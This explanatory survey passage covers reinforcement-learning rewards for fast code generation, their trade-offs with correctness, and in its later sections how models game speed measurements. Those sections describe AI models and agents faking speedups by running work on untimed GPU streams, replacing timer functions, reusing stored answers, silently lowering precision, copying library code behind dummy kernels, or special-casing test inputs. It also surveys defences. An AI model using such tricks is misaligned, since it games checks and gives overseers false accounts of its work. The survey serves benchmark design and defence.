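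The researchers moved the timing to a separate cluster that isolates each run. In a test with about 20 repeated measurements, a program's average percentile had a standard deviation of only 2.1 points. The timing service still became faster or slower over time, for example after software upgrades. To compare new programs with times recorded earlier for human-written programs, they rescaled the old times with a slope and an offset. This raised the rank correlation between old and new times from 0.54 to 0.96.

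Even this service sometimes returned no usable result, and in the worst period up to 41.6% of executions fell back to the training machines. The researchers trusted those machines to check correctness but not to measure speed, so they counted a speed test that passed there as a timeout. These bad periods lasted between about 60 and 280 of a training run's 10,000 steps and did not show up in averages over the whole run.

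### Where to apply the time pressure

Once the times are reliable, a time requirement can enter before, during or after the run.

The choice of speed tests before the run can affect the score. In one version, Chambon and colleagues kept tests on which human solutions averaged less than 2 seconds, set a limit of 0.5 seconds for each, and let a program exceed it on up to 10% of them. This gave Qwen 2.5 7B a p50 score of 29.2%. When they kept only tests with an average below 0.1 seconds, the score was 20.2%, no better than without any time requirement.

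The tester can tighten the time limit during the run. A limit of 0.5 seconds on every test gave 29.4%, compared with 22.1% for a limit of 2 seconds. Models trained with limits based on the human times for each separate test did badly. After half the usual training, their p100 scores were 31.0% to 35.5%, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% for two models with other time requirements. The fastest human program on one test may use a different algorithm from the fastest on another, so perhaps no single program can meet all the limits.

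The tester can rank a program by running it for up to 10 seconds per test, finding its percentile among the running times of human-written programs on that test, and averaging the percentiles. Rewarding correct programs with an average percentile of 30 or less gave the highest p50 score, 31.3%.

The researchers estimate that two single training runs must differ by about 2 points at p50 for the difference to be significant. The best scores of the three approaches (29.2%, 29.4% and 31.3%) differ by at most 2.1 points, so good settings matter more than where the requirement enters.

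One training run with the 7B model takes 64 GPUs about a day, so the researchers first screened the candidate reward rules without training. They applied each rule to human solutions of known speed and checked whether better solutions received higher rewards. A rule's result on this check predicted the p30 score in later training runs fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

### Combining correctness and speed

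The researchers also varied the formula that turns correctness and speed into one number. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B with the ranking approach, after the same amount of training on the new tests:

| Reward | Correct (p100) | Top 50% (p50) | Top 30% (p30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| All or nothing: correct and top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Correctness first, then a bonus for the top 30% | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
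| Correctness first, then a continuous speed score | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Correctness and top 30%, added | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model trained with a speed-only reward ended up writing no correct programs. The additive reward lowered correctness by more than ten points, as one would expect from the example with four programs.

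Training with the continuous score preserved correctness but improved speed much less than training with the binary rules. Chambon and colleagues think the continuous score passes more timing noise to the model. A program's percentile moved by about 3 points when they measured it again. Every such movement changes a continuous reward, but it affects a binary reward only when the program is close to the threshold. The share of the reward that depends on speed may also matter. Under the continuous score, a wrong program gets −1 and a correct one gets between 0 and 1. When the researchers narrowed the range for correct programs to 0.5 to 1, the p50 score fell further, to 21.4%.

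The case against adding rewards is weaker for a stronger model. CWM 32B, a larger model from Meta, scored 49.9% at p50 with the additive reward and 50.4% with the all-or-nothing reward, and the additive reward lowered correctness by only about two points. CWM solves far more of these problems correctly, so it probably writes fewer wrong programs for an additive rule to reward.

### Changes to GRPO

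All-or-nothing rewards are sparse. At the start of training, 40% to 50% of the groups can have no differences in reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The researchers had the model write more programs per problem, 16 in the main experiments, so that at least one was more likely to succeed. They also updated the model on larger batches so that timing errors would average out, which improved p50 scores by up to 35% and p30 scores by up to 60%.

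Another change was to subtract the group's mean from each reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one program out of 16 gets a reward of 1, perhaps because of a lucky timing, and the others get 0. The successful program's reward is 0.94 above the mean. If eight of the 16 succeed, each success is 0.5 above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation would change these values to 3.9 and 1, so the isolated success, which is less trustworthy, would have about four times the weight of each of the eight successes instead of about twice.

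The researchers also stopped adjusting for the length of each answer, because the adjustment penalizes long failed answers too little. Finally, they discarded programs that were more than 30 training steps old. The timing service may have changed speed since then, and a program shouldn't earn a higher reward because it ran when the service was faster. This improved scores by 5%.

### Results for three models

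The next table compares three rewards: correctness on the original tests (the standard method), correctness on the new tests, and the all-or-nothing reward.

| Model and reward | Correct (p100) | Top 50% (p50) | Top 30% (p30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correctness, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all or nothing | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
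| Qwen 2.5 32B, correctness, original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, correctness, new tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, all or nothing | 55.7% | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| CWM 32B, correctness, original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% |
| CWM 32B, correctness, new tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% |
| CWM 32B, all or nothing | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% |

CWM 32B's p50 score rose from 30.7% to 50.4%. About five of those 20 points came from the better tests and the rest from the time requirement. Dividing the p50 score by the p100 score gives the share of correct programs that ranked in the faster half of the human solutions. That share was 44% with the standard method and 72% with the all-or-nothing reward.

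Chambon and colleagues say correctness is preserved, which is true relative to the standard method. But Qwen 2.5 32B scored 4.3 points lower on correctness than it did when trained with the correctness reward on the new tests. With rules that reward correctness first and add a bonus for speed, the model lost less than a point, and its p50 scores were still between 36% and 38%.

The absolute scores at strict thresholds depend heavily on how the human times are corrected. When the researchers rescored the same programs with a range of corrections, one model's share in the top 10% varied from 5.8% to 41.1%. The order of the models stayed largely the same, so comparisons between rewards are more reliable than claims about how a model ranks among humans.

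### Transfer, and what the model learned

The researchers tested whether the gains carry over to LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Its tests are too short for percentile thresholds, so the researchers compared programs by their total time over all the tests of a problem. Each model wrote 20 programs per problem, and its median correct program was used for the comparison. CWM 32B with the all-or-nothing reward produced faster programs than the standard version on 82.9% of the problems, not counting ties.

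Some of that lead comes from better tests, because CWM with a correctness reward and more correctness tests already beat the standard version on 73.0% of the problems. A count of wins also doesn't measure how much faster the programs are. Correctness fell from 56.4% to 53.9%, mostly on hard problems.

To find out how the programs had become faster, the researchers took each model's fastest correct program out of 20 for each DMC-Optim test problem and had GPT-OSS 120B classify the differences. CWM with a time requirement was faster than the standard version in 200 of 224 pairs. Of the 174 pairs that GPT-OSS 120B could classify, 47% were wins through faster input and output, 34% through small savings such as tighter loops or fewer temporary objects, and only 13% through better asymptotic complexity. The best human solutions beat the same standard version through better complexity in 22% of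 cases.

The comparison depends on a judge that identified the faster program only 68% of the time. A manual review confirmed 94.8% of the judge's verdicts on complexity, but the judge left 22% of the pairs unclassified, and those may include the more unusual optimisations. In a direct comparison, the best human solution was faster than the trained model's best program in 67% of the cases where their speeds differed.

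### Afterburner: learning to revise

In the experiments above, the model has to write a fast program in one go. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, instead trains the model to revise programs. It gives the model a problem, an existing program and that program's measured time or memory use, and asks for a better version. The system keeps the new version if it measures better, then repeats.

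For training and testing, they built Venus, a Python dataset with an average of 106.6 human solutions per task, far more than their earlier benchmark, Mercury. Unlike Mercury's Beyond score, Venus's scores are true percentiles, so a program's score is the share of human solutions that are no faster.

Afterburner's reward is a weighted sum of three parts. The first is for the correct output format. The second is 1 for repairing a broken program, 0.5 for keeping a working one correct, −0.5 for leaving a broken one broken and −1 for breaking a working one. The third measures the saving in time, or in memory if that is the goal:

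$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{old}} - T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

The tanh function keeps this part between −1 and 1.

Qwen 2.5 3B solved only 28% of the tasks before any training. After reinforcement learning, its pass@1 rose from 47% to 62% over repeated revisions, and its average efficiency percentile rose from 31% to 45%. A version fine-tuned on pairs of slow and fast programs stopped improving after a few rounds. The measurements helped during use as well as during training. Withholding them from the reinforcement-learning model during use lowered its running-time score after four rounds from 40.8% to 34.2%.

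The training also produced many more very slow programs. Afterburner's program was slower than every human solution on 7.33% of the tasks, compared with 0.33% for the untrained model. It was faster than every human solution on 8.00%, up from 0.67%. Solving more tasks explains only a small part of the rise in slow programs, because their share of correct programs also rose, from about 1% to about 12%.

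Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to wider exploration, but the reward formula may also contribute. The efficiency part of the reward is −0.995 for a revision that takes four times as long as the original and −1 for one that takes a hundred times as long, so making a slow program even slower adds almost no penalty. A slow program that repairs a broken one also still earns the full point for correctness.

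### RLPF: rewards for partial progress

Running time is also hard to use as a reward when the model rarely writes a working program, because there are then hardly any running times to compare. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on the systems-software tasks of PerfCodeBench. Before this training, the model solved only 11.1% of the test tasks.

They give failed programs small rewards according to how far they got. For correct programs, the main part of the reward is the share of the gap between a simple baseline program and an expert's reference solution that the program closes:

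$$g = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{baseline}} - T}{T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{reference}}},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

A program gets a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline and another 0.10 for matching the reference. Every correct program gets at least 0.15, so even the slowest one earns more than any wrong one. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the reference 2 seconds, the rewards are:

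| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the answer | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | 0 |
| Crashes | 0.05 |
| Wrong output | 0.10 |
| Correct, 12 seconds | 0.15 |
| Correct, 9 seconds | 0.29 |
| Correct, 4 seconds | 0.91 |
| Correct, 2 seconds or less | 1.26 |

Jing and colleagues compared this reward with simpler ones on 306 test tasks. The last column is the average of g over all the tasks, with failures counted as 0.

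| Training reward | Correct | Faster than the baseline | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| RLPF without the 0.10 bonus | 39.9% | 31.0% | 25.1% |

The correctness reward alone produces most of the gain in correctness, taking the model from 11.1% to 50.0%. Adding the speed reward increases the share of correct programs that beat the baseline, from 63% with the correctness reward alone to 85% with RLPF.

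The last row is hard to explain. Removing a bonus of 0.10 lowered the share of correct programs by almost 15 percentage points, to well below the share reached with the plain correctness reward. All the variants used the same random seed, so we can't tell from these results how much training runs differ by chance, which may be a lot. Jing and colleagues write that the comparison can't establish that each component is necessary.

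Expert solutions are hard to obtain for every training task. When the researchers used correct programs by GPT-5.4 as references instead, the model still closed 36.5% of the gap. On EffiBench-X, which was not used in training, RLPF made programs only 3.9% faster on average, and the trained model's program was faster on 57.9% of the problems that both versions solved.

### Comparing instruction counts within a group

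A method from the Qwen team at Alibaba needs neither human times nor an expert solution. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* compares each program with the other correct programs in its group, using the negative logarithm of the instruction count, C = −log N. The slowest correct program gets a reward of 1, and the others get more according to

$$R = 1 + (C - C_{\min}) \cdot \frac{\min(1,\; C_{\max} - C_{\min})}{C_{\max} - C_{\min}}$$

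The fastest program can get a reward of at most 2. A program that fails a test gets 0, and answers without a usable function or in the wrong format get negative rewards. With natural logarithms, programs that execute 8, 4 and 2 billion instructions get 1, 1.5 and 2. Each halving of the number of instructions counts equally, whatever the size of the task.

If two programs differ by 1% in instruction count, their rewards are 1 and 1.01. Suppose every program in the group is correct and half get each reward. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the group had failed. The researchers suggest that this amplification explains why speed improved quickly with GRPO but correctness declined later in training.

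Correctness was more stable with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group from each program's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a group of m programs, the result is m/(m − 1) times the difference from the whole group's mean, so RLOO's advantages are almost the same as those of the modified GRPO that Chambon and colleagues used. Rounding the rewards before using GRPO also stabilised correctness.

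The final method has two stages. The first trains the model on pairs of better and worse programs, and the second uses RLOO with the speed reward. In 90% of the pairs, the two programs differ in correctness. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, pass@1 on Mercury rose from 77.2% to 90.8% and the Beyond score from 74.8% to 79.0%. On EvalPerf, the normalised speed score rose from 77.6% to 88.8%, but the first stage alone reached 88.5%.

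### Where the methods agree

These systems use different models, tasks and measurements, but several of their findings match. RLPF, the all-or-nothing reward and the instruction-count reward guarantee that a wrong program never receives a higher reward than a correct one. Afterburner's additive reward doesn't guarantee this, and additive rewards also performed poorly in small-model experiments on DMC-Optim.

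Combining several rewards can lower a model's score even when none of them is for speed. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used four added rewards, for format, syntax, static checks and passing the tests. DiffuCoder's HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 57.3% with all four at once, but only to 64.6% when they were introduced one after another. Qwen2.5-Coder lost only about one point with all four at once.

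Demanding inputs helped in both studies that tested them. In the Qwen team's study, inputs that separate fast from slow algorithms raised the Beyond score from 76.9% to 79.2% but lowered pass@1 on Mercury from 90.7% to 87.5%.

The evidence on graded rewards conflicts. A continuous speed score did much worse than a threshold on DMC-Optim, while RLPF and the Qwen team both use graded rewards and report gains. Neither tried a threshold, which might have worked better there too. The Qwen team's instruction counts also contain very little noise for a graded reward to pass on. RLPF lacks this advantage because it times each program only once during training, but most of its reward depends on speed. The slowest correct program gets 0.05 more than a wrong one, and the fastest correct program gets 1.11 more than the slowest.

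### Must correctness be traded for speed?

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied this question directly in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained separate copies of a model with rewards of increasing strictness. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and they varied k from 2 to 6 and also tried no limit. A slow brute-force program can earn the full reward when k is small, but usually not when k is large.

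They then ran all the models on the full tests for LiveCodeBench's hard problems, where a program has to be correct and fast enough. Stricter training reduced the number of programs that exceeded the time or memory limit but increased the number of wrong answers by about as much, so the share of solved problems hardly changed.

A program that runs out of time may also be incorrect, but the timeout hides the mistake. The researchers therefore reran these programs with a hundred times the time limit and had a language model judge the ones that still didn't finish. The trade-off remained after they reclassified 5% to 32% of the time and memory failures as incorrect.

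Correctness fell only on problems near the limit of what the model could solve, which were the hard problems for the 32B model and included medium ones for a 7B model. The results of Chambon and colleagues fit this pattern. CWM solved 98% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems with or without a time requirement, but the requirement lowered its score on the hard ones from 29.8% to 25.8%. On DMC-Optim, where even the problems labelled hard are easier for CWM, a time requirement did not reduce correctness at any difficulty level.

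The loss on hard problems may be partly due to lower consistency. With ten attempts per problem, a version of CWM trained to reach the top 50% and the standard version both solved 44.7% of hard LiveCodeBench problems. The researchers had also removed the time limits from these tests, so a correct but very slow program counted as a full success.

Zheng and colleagues found a way to choose a point on the trade-off without further training. They take the numerical weights of a model with a loose reward and one with a strict reward and combine them:

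$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}$$

Values of α between 0 and 1 give models that behave like those trained with intermediate rewards. Values above 1 give models with even fewer time and memory failures than the strict model, but more wrong answers. On the 141 problems that both the α = 2 model and the strict model solved, the α = 2 model's programs were on average 1.14 times as fast. The average was 1.30 times as fast on those problems where the strict model's program took more than a second.

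Although the overall score stays steady across values of α, the set of problems solved changes considerably. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were solvable at every value of α, 28.5% at none, and the other 47.2% only at some. A developer who can test many programs could therefore generate them with several of these models instead of one.

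## How models exploit flaws in speed measurement

Reward hacking is when a model raises its score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Speed scores leave more room for this than pass/fail tests because they have no maximum. A program that honestly passes every test can't raise its pass/fail score by cheating, but a correct program with a speedup of 1.2 can always score higher, and a false speedup can be far larger than any real one.

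In reinforcement learning, one false speedup also changes how training affects the legitimate programs. Suppose the reward is the speedup, and a GRPO group contains three legitimate programs with speedups of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a fourth program has a false speedup of 18, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three have advantages of about −0.6, so training discourages even the fastest legitimate program.

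Speed tests are also easier to tamper with, because the timed program often runs in the same process as the code that times it.

### Timing a graphics processor

Most of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, the small, heavily used routines that run on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 tasks in which a model receives code written with PyTorch, a standard neural network library, and has to write kernels that return the same result faster.

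GPUs work asynchronously, so the main program, which runs on the CPU, puts kernels into a queue called a stream and continues without waiting for them to finish. If the program reads the clock immediately afterwards, it measures only the time taken to queue the kernels. Testers therefore put one marker into the stream before the kernel and another after it, and the GPU records when it reaches each one.

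GPU timings are noisy too. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write faster kernels, using running time as the reward. Each test had its own GPU and ran the old and new programs in random order for 30 minutes. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip maker Nvidia, fixes the GPU's clock frequency and clears its cache before every timed run. These precautions don't help if the program does its work outside the timing markers.

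### How programs get false speedups

A GPU can have several streams, but KernelBench's timing markers covered only the main one. In CUDA-L1's early training, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) moved work to other streams. The second marker could then record the end time before the work was done, although the result was ready by the time the checker read it. The overall speedup appeared to be 18×. The final system, trained and tested after Li and colleagues had fixed the flaw, had a mean speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×. Another trick was to return an object that looked like a result but did the calculation only when the checker read it.

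Programs can also reuse answers from earlier runs, as a few did in PerfArena. A flaw in the test setup can supply the answer too. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) found that KernelBench ran the reference solution just before the generated kernel, so the kernel's output could be placed in memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the output would then pass. For their own training, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues ran the generated kernel first. They also enlarged many inputs, because the fixed time needed to start a kernel had made up much of the measured time.

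Some programs interfere with the timer, for example by replacing the function that reports the elapsed time. Others calculate with 16-bit numbers where the task specifies 32-bit ones, then convert the result to 32 bits. This is faster and moves half as much data, but each number has about three reliable decimal digits instead of seven.

The simplest exploit is to call the existing library instead of writing a new kernel. Baronio and colleagues' reward for a correct program was 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, so a copy of the PyTorch code earned about 1.3, while a newly written kernel that ran at half PyTorch's speed earned 0.8. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) list several ways such copies are disguised. Some programs call the library and then add a kernel that does nothing useful, such as adding zero to every number. Others contain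 a real kernel but never run it.

### How often it happens

For SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimise kernels over several rounds. They rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking. The most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
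| Work on a stream the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored answers | 67 | 1.6% |

These figures include only programs that the checks flagged, so they omit undetected exploits and may include some harmless programs. They also come from agents competing for speed, so they are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary programming.

Baronio and colleagues saw frequent copying with a small model that could rarely write a correct kernel. When every original attempt fails, a copy is the only program with a positive reward, and training reinforces it strongly. Switching to a more capable model helped, but on tasks that combined several operations, that model sometimes wrote kernels only for the trivial ones and left the computationally intensive one to PyTorch.

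Stronger models can also find subtler exploits. PERFOPT-Bench, the benchmark of deliberately slow programs, runs on an ordinary processor, and some of its largest speedups also came from shortcuts. In one case, an agent studied how the validation code used the program and then rewrote the program to suit that code. Cui and colleagues list seven shortcuts, six by agents using GPT-5.5 and one by an agent using Kimi K2.6. They discarded one apparent speedup of 110×. They retested the agents in the other six cases with stricter instructions and measured valid speedups of 1.0× to 13.1×, so some of these agents could also make the program much faster by legitimate means. The audit covered only suspicious results, and a single expert reviewed them, so it doesn't give a reliable rate of shortcuts for either model.

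### Cheating or legitimate optimisation

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one clear case, in which the task was to replace every negative number in a table with zero. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. If the table had exactly the dimensions used in the test, GPT-5.5's program returned it unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374×. For any other dimensions, it ran a proper kernel.

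In three other tasks, the correct answer is zero for every input. One of them reduces each row to a single number and then subtracts the row's average, which is that same number. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned zeros without doing the calculation, which produced speedups of 34× to 235×. The code would pass any correctness test, and an engineer might well write the same thing. Zhang and colleagues considered the tasks flawed and removed them.

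Lower precision can also be legitimate. KernelBench timed PyTorch at full 32-bit precision, although Nvidia GPUs since 2020 can multiply matrices much faster by rounding the numbers slightly. One line of PyTorch code turns this faster mode on. A generated program that used it could appear to beat PyTorch without containing a better kernel.

Zhang and colleagues turned the faster mode on in the baseline and added hidden test inputs. The mean speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Much of this drop comes from the fairer baseline rather than from exposing cheating. On tasks that combine several operations, the new baseline alone lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The hidden inputs mattered more on single operations, where they lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 with the old baseline.

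Benchmark designers also disagree about programs written for one input size. A compiler can produce faster code for a loop that always runs 64 times than for one of unknown length. Zhang and colleagues consider writing for one size normal practice for GPU kernels and keep the sizes fixed in their hidden tests. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, counts hard-coded sizes as reward hacking and varies the sizes. Fixed sizes suit a kernel for one particular neural network, which may only ever see one size, but a kernel in a general library has to handle many.

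Benchmarks differ on whether a program may call existing libraries. SOL-ExecBench accepts programs built on Nvidia's own libraries, while CANN Bench forbids passing the work to an existing kernel for the same operation. Someone who only wants fast software should prefer the library if it is faster. Calling it is cheating only if the task was to write something new, so that requirement needs to be in the instructions.

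### Defences and their limits

**Separate processes.** SOL-ExecBench runs each submission in its own process, so one submission can't affect the next. The submission can still reach the timing functions, so the test software checks before and after each run that they haven't been replaced. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) keeps the timer out of the kernel's reach. It installs the kernel in the software that serves a language model to users, and a client in another process measures how quickly replies arrive. This measurement is less sensitive to the kernel's speed, because one kernel may account for only a small part of the reply time.

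**Full synchronisation.** Li and colleagues made the second marker wait for all the program's streams. Lin and colleagues ban extra streams and watch for hidden threads. The ban rules out some honest programs that would run faster with several streams. Gao and colleagues restrict such programs too, because their tools can't yet observe every stream reliably.

Testing a program on new random values exposes most stored answers. Lin and colleagues also move the input to a new memory address before each run, because some programs used the address to recognise a repeated input. But neither new values from the same range nor a table of a different size would have exposed the 374× shortcut. Zhang and colleagues caught it by keeping the table the same size and reversing the sign of every number.

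Random inputs can also hide mistakes. One task averages a calculation over about a billion random numbers. Kimi K2.6's kernel matched the numbers with the wrong labels, but the average hardly changed, so the kernel passed all the hidden tests with a speedup of 8.3. The mismatch may have been accidental.

**Code review.** Tehrani and colleagues first check automatically whether the program's main code refers to a new kernel. This catches a kernel that is never mentioned again, but not one that only adds zeros, so a language model then reviews the code. Baronio and colleagues give no reward to any answer that contains certain PyTorch functions or Python's error-handling statements, which models had used to fall back on PyTorch when their own kernel failed. These blunter rules also reject programs that handle errors for good reasons.

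Models that review code for hacks often disagree. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after the stricter tests. At least one model flagged 48 of them, but both flagged only 6. The researchers judged four of those six to be hacks and two to be legitimate.

Even among these four, one is doubtful. The kernel multiplies a row of numbers together, records each intermediate product, and stops once the product reaches exactly zero, leaving zeros in the remaining places. Claude wrote that this would give wrong answers for inputs whose product never reaches zero, but in that case the kernel doesn't stop early. It gives a wrong answer only if an infinite or undefined value appears in the row after the product has reached zero.

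Reviewers also need readable code. Lin and colleagues found submissions that contained machine code disguised as text. Gao and colleagues leave the checking of precompiled programs to human reviewers.

**Checks on large gains.** In CUDA-L1, a sharp rise in reward triggers a review by another model, which is given the three most similar known exploits. CUDA-L1 also caps unusually high rewards, which reduces the influence of genuine breakthroughs too. Any speedup measured above 3× is measured again on a second GPU. This catches timing errors, but an exploit would usually work on the second GPU as well.

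**The hardware's limit.** Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the GPU could do the work:

$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

The table in the 374× example has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers, or about 6.4 GB. Reading it and writing the result moves 12.9 GB, which takes at least 2.7 ms on the GPU that Zhang and colleagues used, since its memory transfers at most 4.8 TB per second. A real 374× speedup would therefore require a baseline that takes at least a second to do a job that should take a few milliseconds.

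The limit also gives the score a ceiling. If T is the program's time and B the baseline's, SOL-ExecBench's score is

$$S = \frac{B - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T - T_{\text{limit}}) + (B - T_{\text{limit}})}$$

A program as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A program that beats the limit triggers an audit instead of earning a higher score. The audit is necessary because the limit is calculated only from the sizes of the inputs, not their values, so a legitimate mathematical shortcut can also beat it.

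A false speedup doesn't trigger the audit if the kernel's runtime stays above the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 ms, the baseline takes 3 ms and a legitimate kernel takes 2.5 ms, for a score of 0.57. A kernel that secretly uses lower precision and takes 1.5 ms would score 0.80. Only the accuracy check or a code review could catch it.
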